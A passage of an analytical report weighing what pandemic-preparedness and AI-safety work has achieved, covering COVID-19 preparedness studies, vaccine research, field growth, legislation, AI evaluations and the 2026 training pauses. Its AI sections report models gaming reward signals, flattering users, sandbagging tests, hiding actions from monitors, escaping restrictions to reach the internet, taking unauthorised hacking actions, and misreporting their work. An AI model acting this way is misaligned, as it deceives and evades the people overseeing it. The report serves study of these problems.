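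The result disappeared, though, when Ledesma and colleagues used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Many poor countries don't register most deaths, so all these estimates come from statistical models. For countries scoring below 40 on the index, the model the researchers preferred estimated two to three times as many deaths as the World Health Organization's. They think the other models rely too heavily on official counts. They may be right, since a post-mortem study in Zambia found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as officials had reported. But the case for preparedness still depends on which model estimates the unregistered deaths. Several of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which had helped create the index.

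Undercounting and age also can't explain why the *Lancet* team found no association, because that team had corrected for both and used death estimates from the same institute. The two teams handled income differently, and the *Lancet* team also adjusted for more of the other differences between countries. In a 2024 reply, Dieleman, Bollyky and others argued that tests of preparedness measures must properly account for national income.

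Later studies have narrowed the disagreement. Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, summarise their 2025 study, which controlled for income and corruption and treated islands separately. In non-island countries, ten extra points on the index predicted about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000 people in a country that would otherwise have had 100. On islands the score made no difference, but islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere. Many islands had closed their borders, a measure the World Health Organization was still advising against at the end of February 2020.

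Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records, which leave less to estimate. Countries with higher index scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link weakened when they analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately. A modest benefit could easily go undetected in groups that small, but Jang and colleagues think the index mostly reflects a country's general capability.

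The risk environment had the strongest link with lower mortality of any category in the studies by Boyd and by Ledesma. It was also the only category that still predicted fewer deaths when Ledesma and colleagues used the other death estimates. But pandemic planners have less influence over it than over any other category. The comparisons therefore give some evidence that preparedness in a broad sense helped, but little evidence that the plans and laws that make up much of the index did.

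### What earlier research did for the vaccines

A country's score is a poor guide to the value of particular investments, and vaccines are the best example. In May 2020, *Alternative Global Health Security Indexes for Risk Analysis of COVID-19* said it was hard to be optimistic about COVID-19 because there was still no vaccine for SARS or MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine that December, less than eleven months after Chinese scientists released the virus's genome. The fastest vaccine before that, for mumps, took about four years to develop.

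Most COVID-19 vaccines prompt the immune system to recognise the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. The protein changes shape during entry, and the most useful antibodies bind to it before the change. In 2017 Barney Graham of the US National Institutes of Health, the structural biologist Jason McLellan and their colleagues showed that replacing two amino acids in the MERS spike held it in its earlier shape. The Moderna, Pfizer–BioNTech, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax vaccines all use the same technique.

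Graham was deliberately preparing for outbreaks. He wanted researchers to develop a prototype vaccine for each dangerous family of viruses, and he and Moderna had been planning a trial run with the Nipah virus to see how fast they could make a vaccine. They switched to the new coronavirus, settled on a design by 13 January 2020, and injected the first volunteer on 16 March. But Graham and McLellan had developed their approach on RSV, a common virus that puts many infants in hospital. Drug companies already had good commercial reasons to want an RSV vaccine.

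The messenger RNA technology in the Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech vaccines came mostly from general biomedical science. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that altering one of the building blocks of messenger RNA stopped it from provoking a harmful immune reaction. Other researchers developed the fatty particles that carry RNA into cells, largely for drugs that silence faulty genes. BioNTech's founders were mainly interested in cancer. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is a partial exception, because it offered Moderna up to $25 million in 2013 with epidemics in mind.

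Other vaccines give a rough idea of how much each ingredient mattered. The German company CureVac used the stabilised spike but left its RNA unaltered, and its vaccine was about 48% effective, compared with about 95% for Pfizer–BioNTech's. CureVac also used a lower dose and faced newer variants, so the unaltered RNA may not explain the whole gap. Oxford and AstraZeneca used neither RNA nor the stabilised spike, and their vaccine still prevented about 70% of cases in its early trials. Without the earlier coronavirus research, the world would probably still have had a vaccine, but it would have been less effective or come later.

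Governments and charities founded the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in 2017, after candidate Ebola vaccines had gone largely untested until the West African epidemic was under way. CEPI funds vaccines that companies have little commercial reason to develop, and MERS was on its first list of targets. On 23 January 2020, when there were fewer than 1,000 confirmed COVID-19 cases worldwide, it announced funding for three coronavirus vaccines. Moderna received only about $1 million, to make doses for its first trial. CEPI later committed hundreds of millions of dollars to the Novavax and Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccines. The Oxford team had been testing a MERS vaccine in people since 2018, using the same harmless carrier virus as its COVID-19 vaccine.

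Pfizer and BioNTech developed the first vaccine without CEPI's money, so it would probably have arrived at about the same time if CEPI had never existed. Most of the public money came from the American government after the pandemic had begun, and the trials were quick partly because so many people were catching the virus. CEPI probably made more difference to poorer countries. It helped set up COVAX, a scheme that delivered nearly two billion doses, although many arrived much later than planned.

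Nobody knows how much time the earlier work on coronaviruses saved, but even a month would have been valuable. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year, an average of 1.65 million a month. John Ioannidis and his colleagues estimated about 2.5 million by late 2024, or some 55,000 a month. Suppose a month's delay would have meant losing an average month's benefit, and value each life at $5,000, which is what a good health programme spends to save one. Bringing vaccination forward by a month was then worth about $275 million on the lower estimate and more than $8 billion on the higher one. CEPI had raised roughly $750 million before the pandemic. Preparedness work costing that much would have been worth the money if it brought vaccination forward by about three months on the lower estimate, or three days on the higher.

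Graham's group had bet only that some member of a known virus family would cause trouble, which is much easier than predicting this particular virus. RNA vaccines need even less foresight because the same method works against many viruses. They are close to what Wildavsky meant by resilience.

### Preparedness since the emergency

Bertozzi, Fan and colleagues, in the latest edition of *Disease Control Priorities*, describe a cycle of panic and neglect that COVID-19 did not end. American policy fits this pattern, as one would expect from the studies of voters who reward relief but not preparation. Congress let the main federal preparedness law expire on 30 September 2023 (Lutter 2024, *Are U.S. Health Agencies Prepared for the Next Pandemic*). The White House pandemic preparedness office that Congress had created had almost no staff by mid-2025. That August the health department began winding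 down 22 RNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, and in January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization.

Other countries have kept more of their promises. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but governments can't sign it until they agree on how to share virus samples and the vaccines made from them. They were still negotiating in early 2026. The World Bank opened a Pandemic Fund in 2022 with about $2 billion from donors, but the estimated shortfall in preparedness funding was more than $10 billion a year. In December 2025, CEPI took over one of the projects the United States had cancelled, offering Moderna up to $54 million to finish testing a bird flu vaccine.

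## Surveys and counts: the field's size, its policy record and insiders' estimates

Nobody keeps a register of risk specialists, so every count depends on who qualifies. The best recent count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The author listed the organisations in the field, estimated the staff of each and added them up. The non-technical figure comes from 45 organisations with 489 full-time posts between them. This method misses academics who work on AI safety outside the listed organisations. In *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, the author suspects that academic numbers have grown faster than the rest, so the true total could be much higher.

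Growth on this scale weakens the argument from neglect. If every doubling of the field removes the same amount of risk, a newcomer in 2025 would have reduced risk by only 36% as much as a newcomer in 2022, because the field was 2.75 times as large.

For existential and global catastrophic risk as a whole, publications are easier to count than people. Florian Jehn and colleagues (2025) found 3,437 documents that mention either term in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work, with about 150 new ones a year. A search for those phrases misses most research on vaccines or nuclear deterrence, and it picks up papers that use the words only in passing. Still, the literature is much smaller than the one on climate change. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues, 2022) mentions an earlier study that covered 191,276 climate papers, more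 than fifty times as many.

The largest sums that people quote for the field are mostly money promised rather than spent. Bliss thinks donors' commitments to effective altruism probably still exceeded $10 billion after Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed and wiped out a fortune once valued at $29 billion. Those commitments cover all of the movement's causes, including global health, and donors will spend the money over many years.

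Annual spending is much lower. Open Philanthropy gave roughly $50 million to AI safety in 2023, and foundations together gave about $30 million to $50 million a year to nuclear security in the early 2020s. NASA has been spending more than $200 million a year on planetary defence, much of it on a new space telescope. Including or excluding NASA probably changes the total more than any mistake in adding up the grants.

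### What governments did

In September 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published *Our Common Agenda*, which discussed existential risks and the interests of future generations. The report led to a Summit of the Future in September 2024. According to Bliss, people expected the summit to produce a declaration on future generations, a special envoy for them and an obligation to report on global catastrophic risks.

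Governments adopted the declaration, which is not legally binding. They took note of the proposal for an envoy without creating the post, and agreed to review progress in 2028. In July 2025 the UN published a Global Risk Report based on a survey of about 1,100 people in 136 countries. It recorded their views on which dangers were important and how well prepared international institutions were, but it didn't commit any government to act.

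The United States went a little further when Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. The Act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction. It gave the Department of Homeland Security and the federal emergency agency a year to assess pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. RAND, a research organisation that works for the government, carried out the assessment and published it in October 2024, about ten months late. RAND judged that the danger from pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI was growing.

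The Act also required the two agencies to write a strategy for protecting civilians after a catastrophe and to test it in an exercise. Nearly four years later, neither a finished strategy nor an exercise seems to be public. An assessment is a sensible first step, but it protects people only once an agency changes its plans.

Risk specialists' contribution to these measures is also hard to establish. Bliss writes that the advocates he studied took a leading role in many recent policy efforts, but he promised them confidentiality and describes particular projects only with their permission. Outsiders therefore lack the documents and dates needed to test the claim by process tracing.

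Citations in policy documents are a common substitute for that kind of evidence, but counting them doesn't show how policymakers used the research. Bornmann and colleagues describe three kinds of use. In instrumental use, a finding directly affects a decision, for instance when an emergency agency stockpiles food because of a paper on nuclear winter. In conceptual use, research gradually changes how officials think. In symbolic use, a politician picks out a finding to defend a position.

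The counts also vary with the database. By one estimate, policy documents had cited about 1.1% of scientific papers, but Bornmann and colleagues found nearly 5% using a larger database called Overton. Overton includes publications by think tanks and campaign groups as well as governments, so a risk institute's paper can receive a policy citation from a friendly think tank even if no official has read it.

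But a paper can influence a law that never cites it. Bornmann and colleagues suggest that research typically passes through scientific assessments, policy briefs and then government reports before it reaches legislation. A lack of citations in statutes is therefore weak evidence that research had no effect. By the same reasoning, the many papers cited in RAND's assessment have reached the government but may never change what it does.

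### How legal advocates judge their own work

Bliss's study is the most detailed account of how people in the field decide whether they are being useful. He spent five months in 2021 and 2022 observing 59 online meetings of the Legal Priorities Project, which students and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School had founded in 2020. His 53 interviewees worked full time for 18 organisations, and he attended more than twenty conferences and workshops. Over the three years of research, he began taking part in the group's discussions of strategy. He thinks existential risk matters, and he admits that his good relationship with the advocates probably influenced some of his interpretations.

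The advocates start by looking for a cause that is important, neglected and tractable, meaning that effort could make a difference. The Legal Priorities Project first focused on engineered pandemics because it thought lawsuits might help with unsafe laboratories. It moved towards AI when new opportunities for legal and political action appeared.

They then work backwards from their goal. In an internal document, the group called its goal of safeguarding humanity's long-term potential "far too vague to guide our decision-making". One chain of steps towards the goal began with contacts at organisations that already advised policymakers. Those contacts would lead to relationships with policymakers, who would then come to know and value research on existential risk.

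A group can easily measure the first steps in such a chain, like the number of meetings held, but has trouble observing the last. If there are four steps and each has a 60% chance of leading to the next, a group that always completes the first step will reach the last only about 22% of the time. If nobody knows the chance of success at the final step, good results on the earlier steps are weak evidence that the group is achieving its goal.

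The advocates do ask what would have happened without them. They debated at length whether to comment on the UN's draft declaration on future generations, given what others would say anyway and what else they could do with the time. They plan unusually carefully. In an earlier survey that Bliss cites, only 14% of American public-interest law organisations had extensive formal decision-making procedures.

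Bliss reports that 81 national constitutions mention future generations, but the advocates he interviewed knew that courts might not meaningfully enforce such rights. The group's own documents call for specific measures of performance, but they also count indirect benefits from litigation, such as publicity, new funding and recruits, which even a failed lawsuit can bring. Those benefits may be real, but if a defeat can count as progress, it is hard to say what result would persuade the advocates that a lawsuit had been a mistake.

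### What Rohin Shah's 90% covers

Some insiders have estimated how likely disaster would be without the field's help. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 2019, the interviewer asks Shah, an AI safety researcher then studying for a doctorate at Berkeley, how likely things are to go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". Shah says it feels like 80 to 90%, then leans towards 90%, but objects that nobody can predict the future.

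Readers of the interview soon disagreed about what the number meant. The question was about things going well in general. But AI Impacts summarized the number as the chance that advanced AI won't cause human extinction by working against people, even without further intervention by longtermists, who give great weight to the welfare of distant generations. Shah's own, broader summary in the Alignment Newsletter gives about a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe of any kind.

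These claims differ because a terrorist could use an obedient AI system to design a virus, or a government could use one to keep itself in power forever without killing everybody. One reader pointed out that if the same 90% applied to extinction and to every other lasting disaster, the other disasters would have almost no probability. Shah replied that the narrow version was the best one, and a note in the transcript confirms that he was considering only AI systems that pursue goals other than our own. He warned readers not to take the number too seriously, since on another day he might have said 80% or 95%.

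On any reading, he was not predicting what would happen if nobody worked on safety. He expected AI developers to notice failures and fix them properly, partly because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. Much of his optimism therefore rested on ordinary trial and error, which critics of risk specialists also trust.

His estimate of a 10% total risk depended mainly on his expectation that AI would progress gradually. He put the chance of doom at about 70% if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week. To be consistent, he must have given such a jump at most a one-in-seven chance.

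Shah now leads the safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind. Robert Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, which released the episode in June 2026. Shah said he had found no compelling argument that AI systems will by default acquire goals catastrophically different from humanity's. One of his reasons was that developers were training systems on tasks lasting a week at most, which should teach them to seek quick rewards rather than make long-range plans for power. But he thought such a catastrophe plausible enough to justify a significant amount of work on preventing it.

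### What a 10% risk does and doesn't justify

A 10% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives. The table shows how many of those lives the field would save by removing different shares of the risk, and what a health programme would cost to save as many at $5,000 each.

| Share of the 10% risk removed | Risk that remains | Lives saved in expectation | Cost of saving as many through the health programme |
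|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5% | 400 million | $2 trillion |
| One hundredth | 9.9% | 8 million | $40 billion |
| One ten-thousandth | 9.999% | 80,000 | $400 million |
| None | 10% | 0 | $0 |

Even the third row would justify a larger budget than AI safety probably has. If the field's 1,100 workers cost $200,000 each, a year of their work would have to remove only about 1/18,000 of the risk to match the health programme. But Shah's estimate doesn't help anyone choose between the rows, because it describes the risk if longtermists do no further work. Someone could accept it and still think that further work will achieve nothing.

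Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, estimated that AI lowers the expected value of the future by roughly 10% and that a concerted effort by longtermists could reduce the loss to 5%, according to the Alignment Newsletter's summary of his view. He thought such a large reduction was possible because the problem was so neglected. But neglect alone doesn't show that the work would halve the loss, and the field has grown a great deal since he made the estimate.

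### Asking for concrete successes

These estimates would be more convincing if the field could point to clear successes. In an online discussion among effective altruists, someone asked for concrete examples of longtermists reducing existential risk, of the kind that might persuade a sceptical friend.

One participant listed achievements in AI safety, such as the safety teams at leading companies, but thought it hard to argue that any had demonstrably lowered the risk. Another named *Future Proof*, a report from the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and said it had influenced government policy at the highest levels. A third mentioned the UN's *Our Common Agenda*.

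The most tangible suggestion was research on feeding people after a nuclear winter, using seaweed, greenhouses and protein made from natural gas. Researchers can test whether such foods are safe, how fast factories could produce them and what they would cost. However, the participant's evidence that this work had already reduced existential risk was a survey and a poll. Respondents could give informed opinions about the research but couldn't know whether a government would use it in time.

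The person who had asked the question still found it hard to tell whether the AI examples had reduced the risk. Another participant argued that longtermists had increased it by supplying money and talent to companies building more powerful AI. A third thought that if a movement recruits people by quoting a 17% risk of catastrophe but can't measure how its work lowers that number, it should reconsider its approach.

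A defender answered that nobody can measure the risk of an event that can happen only once, and that most longtermists were too young to have reached influential posts. The first point is right, but it is equally a problem for anyone claiming the work has succeeded. The second is a reason for patience that weakens every year. Someone also suggested that the best successes might have to stay secret because describing them would spread dangerous information. That is plausible in biology, but outsiders have no way to check such successes, so they can't give credit for them.

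In a separate discussion, one participant guessed that they would be at least twice as worried about AI if the whole existential risk community vanished along with everything it had produced. In effect, they were claiming that the field has already at least halved the danger. Christiano gave a similar figure for future work, but the agreement means little because neither had measured anything.

People who join a field usually believe in it already. Suppose 1,000 people consider a career in existential risk, and 100 conclude that the work is effective and take it up. A survey of the profession would show unanimous confidence, even though the other 900 weren't persuaded. Insiders know more about the work than most outsiders, so their opinions are some evidence of whether it is effective, but their agreement with each other is much weaker evidence.

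Shah's optimism deserves somewhat more weight than most self-assessments, because in 2019 his career gave him a reason to exaggerate the danger, yet he called it fairly small. But AI Impacts was looking for people with optimistic arguments when it interviewed him, so he was not a typical insider. He now works for a company that benefits when the public thinks AI is under control.

Advocates could test part of their influence by writing down their predictions first. The Legal Priorities Project already considers the chance that a legislature would act without its help. It could list the bills it might support, record that chance for each, and choose by lottery which ones to work on. If six of ten supported bills passed and three of ten others did, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in favour of the supported bills about 18% of the time. A convincing test would need about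 thirty bills in each group, and legislatures rarely consider that many on existential risk.

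## Artificial intelligence: what risk-focused researchers have changed

Risk specialists in AI work closer to the decisions than the legal advocates Bliss studied. Some invented training methods that companies now use, some test new systems, and some help decide whether a model is ready for release. What followed from their work is therefore easier to trace. It is still hard to say what would have happened without them, because AI companies want products that behave well, legislators would have taken an interest in AI anyway, and an embarrassing accident can change a company's plans even if nobody predicted it.

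### Learning from human preferences

In 2017 Paul Christiano and five colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system towards a goal that people can recognise but can't easily define in code, such as a good backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose which clip looked more like a backflip. A program called the reward model learned to predict these choices. If it gave the clips total scores *A* and *B*, it predicted that the person would choose the first with probability e<sup>*A*</sup>/(e<sup>*A*</sup> + e<sup>*B*</sup>), so scores of 2 and 1 meant a 73% chance. The robot practised whatever scored well, and the person compared more clips. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour.

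Several of the researchers were already worried about catastrophic risk and hoped the method would help keep more capable systems under control. OpenAI then applied the method to language models and reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with a similar method, that November.

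People in the field still argue about whether this made AI safer or mainly easier to sell. The trained models followed instructions better and produced somewhat less abusive text when told to be respectful. But the method rewards whatever the human judge likes, which may not be what the judge would want on reflection. In one early experiment, a simulated hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The flattery arose partly because the company had given more weight to users' approval.

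Christiano argued in 2023 that research on reinforcement learning from human feedback had sped up AI only slightly. He thought simpler methods would have worked nearly as well at the time, and other people would soon have developed this one. He was probably right, since computer scientists had been publishing methods for learning from comparisons for several years before 2017. But by the same reasoning, the research also did less for safety, because a chatbot that ignores its users is a poor product and companies would have found some way to fix it. The specialists probably brought the technique, with its advantages and flaws, forward by a year or two.

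### What the testers can and can't find out

Companies had less reason to develop tests for dangerous abilities. METR, an American non-profit, began in 2022 as a project of Christiano's research centre. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI, led the project, which tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. That year the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute, with an initial £100 million, and Christiano joined its advisory board.

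Ministers were reacting to ChatGPT as well as to the specialists, so Britain might have created a testing body without them. The specialists' influence is clearer in the choice of tests, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could act against its developer's wishes. A company has much less commercial reason to publish how well its model could evade control than how well it writes software.

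Barnett and Thiergart (2024) both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of extinction from AI for many years. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they argue that even good tests can establish a lower bound on a system's abilities but not an upper one, because a model that fails a task might succeed with better tools. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. After other researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

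Company safety policies also assume that a mild version of a dangerous ability will appear early enough to serve as a warning. Barnett and Thiergart argue that this is not guaranteed, because the mild and dangerous versions could appear together. A system might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it.

Testing an AI system for rare misbehaviour is a statistical problem too. Suppose testers give a model 300 opportunities to do something forbidden and it never does. If it misbehaved 1% of the time, it would have about a 5% chance of passing, so the testers can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. But a model used a million times a day could still misbehave nearly 10,000 times daily. This estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

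Outside testers have nevertheless found problems that needed fixing. In a pilot review in 2026, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. AI agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs. An ordinary security firm might have found the same weaknesses, but such firms mostly look for ways outsiders could break in, whereas METR and Redwood were looking for ways the company's own AI could get round its controls.

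A worrying result doesn't necessarily stop a release. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the British institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with restrictions on its use for hacking.

### Who wrote the laws

The Center for AI Safety is best known for a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2024, its lobbying arm was one of three sponsors of SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. Outside groups can formally sponsor bills in California, which usually means they help write them and campaign for them. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

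Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and a narrower bill, SB 53, became law a year later. Its three sponsors were the Secure AI Project, an economic-justice organisation, and Encode, a youth group that began by campaigning against biased algorithms. Nick Beckstead, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, is the philosopher who wrote up Tyler Cowen's complaint about work on existential risk. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

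Few ideas in this field can be traced from a handful of specialists to a statute as clearly as the main requirement in SB 53. In 2023 METR's founders helped develop the idea that a company should publish which dangerous abilities it is watching for and what it will do if they appear. Anthropic adopted such a policy that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. Sixteen companies promised something similar at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. SB 53 then required the largest developers to publish such a policy, as well as to report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers.

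New York's RAISE Act had a less specialised author. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had worked as a computer scientist, introduced it, and Encode campaigned for it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since also passed a frontier AI law.

Legislators would certainly have regulated AI without the specialists. In the month of his veto, Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills, on subjects such as faked images and training data. The specialists added the attention to catastrophe, and probably no one else would have written SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in 2025. The definition covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

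Whether the laws make anyone safer is much less clear. SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose their plans and follow them, and its maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* gives Anthropic's market value as around $1.3 trillion, so a single maximum fine is less than a millionth of that. A company that follows the law may worry more about publicity and lawsuits than about the fine.

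### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted work on their most advanced models. The table lists four of these interruptions and the reason the company gave for each.

| Date | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic paused some training for several weeks | Its models had taken unauthorised actions during tests |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A research model had gained access to the internet |
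| 28 September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did badly in the company's own safety tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment, with no incident involved |

Incidents forced the first two. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, traces Anthropic's pause to two incidents reported in July. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and they couldn't return until their new teams met set security targets. Any large company whose products had broken into other people's computers would probably have done something similar, even if only on legal advice.

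But an incident can force a decision only after somebody notices it. In September, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm about 15 minutes after its research model got round the restrictions, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In July, by contrast, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible for an attack four days after the victim had made it public. People worried about losing control of AI had long argued for the kind of monitoring that worked in September. Without it, OpenAI might not have known what had happened, and there might have been no pause.

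During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, and the company resumed training after 11 days, having repaired them, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. OpenAI later said the pause had come at a competitive cost, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

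The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for the influence of safety staff. Mint reports that the staff found the model sometimes kept working without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately. The September breach involved a different model. OpenAI gave up a launch planned for the following month, and did so just before its annual developer conference and on the day Anthropic released a competing model.

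The company also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. A customer who asks an AI system to edit one file doesn't want it to change ten others and then lie about it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* adds that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate hearing on rogue AI was due that week. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further. The safety tests were probably why the launch stopped in September, but without them, customer complaints might have forced a withdrawal later.

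Anthropic's delay in November is the only one of the four that the company didn't attribute to a fault in an existing model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision proactive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees from building models to work such as alignment and security, in addition to dozens it had already moved. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei described such measures as experiments, with no promise to keep them permanently, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*

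Pressure from specialists may have helped. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned over safety, and in November more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's offices. But Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so investors evidently didn't think the delay would hurt it much. The delay is also short given how fast the work is moving. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. At that rate, a year with a six-week delay would still bring as much progress as about 92 weeks at the old speed.

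Companies had discussed slowing down before any of these incidents became public. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option of a slowdown or temporary pause, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The asteroid search followed a similar sequence: astronomers had a plan ready before the comet hit Jupiter, and the impact created the political will to act on it.

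Critics of the focus on extinction expected this kind of correction. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that any path to extinction has natural checkpoints. For example, AI would need control over weapons, or a fully automated economy that could keep it running without people. They think researchers can deal with the danger at those points by working on present problems, such as manipulation and flawed military systems, without making extinction a global priority. The 2026 pauses partly support this view, because companies responded to failures in existing systems. Rohin Shah's optimism in 2019 also relied on developers noticing and fixing failures. But checkpoints help only if somebody is watching and can stop development, and Richards and colleagues want some research on extinction to continue.

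In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise from its 2023 policy to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The company said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This exception applies in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The old promise may never have constrained the company much if it could withdraw the promise when it became inconvenient. Even without the promise, Anthropic paused some of its training in August because of an accident.

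### Did worrying about AI speed it up?

Some of the companies now racing to build powerful AI exist partly because people were afraid of it. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to Peter Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first big investors. Jaan Tallinn, who later helped found the Cambridge centre, also invested early.

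Documents show a similar motive at OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Musk had publicly recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014. They launched OpenAI in December 2015, and Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017. Altman has since said that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funding and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

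Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted more emphasis on safety. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, $124 million in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried led a second, $580 million in 2022. Both men had donated heavily to existential risk work.

This is stronger evidence of influence than specialists have for most of their successes, but it doesn't prove that they sped AI up by much. Neural networks had begun to beat other methods at recognising images in 2012, and large technology companies were competing to hire people who understood them. In 2017, researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Google also had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT, though it was reluctant to release it and moved much faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A reasonable guess is that powerful AI would have come anyway, perhaps a few years later.

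Amodei argues that someone was going to build AI and that the danger depends on how they do it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He wants companies to compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top. He gives an example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so.

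He concedes that a leading company has more influence but also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, since the company has sometimes given up revenue or part of its lead. In 2022, for instance, it held back an early version of its chatbot Claude, by its own account partly to avoid starting a race, which the release of ChatGPT started a few months later.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that even the best of those practices are still badly inadequate. Amodei also admits that a company can set an example while in second place, which weakens the case for trying to lead.

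An invented example shows what the two sides would need to measure. Suppose the risk of catastrophe from AI is 10%, and each extra year of preparation lowers it by a tenth. A careful new company sets an example that cuts the risk by a fifth, to 8%, but its competition makes powerful AI arrive sooner. If AI arrives one year sooner, the risk without the company would have been 9%, so the company helped. If AI arrives three years sooner, the risk without the company would have been 7.3%, so the company did harm. The break-even point is a little over two years. Nobody knows these numbers for Anthropic, and its founders are unlikely to be neutral judges of them.

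### When AI systems do the safety research

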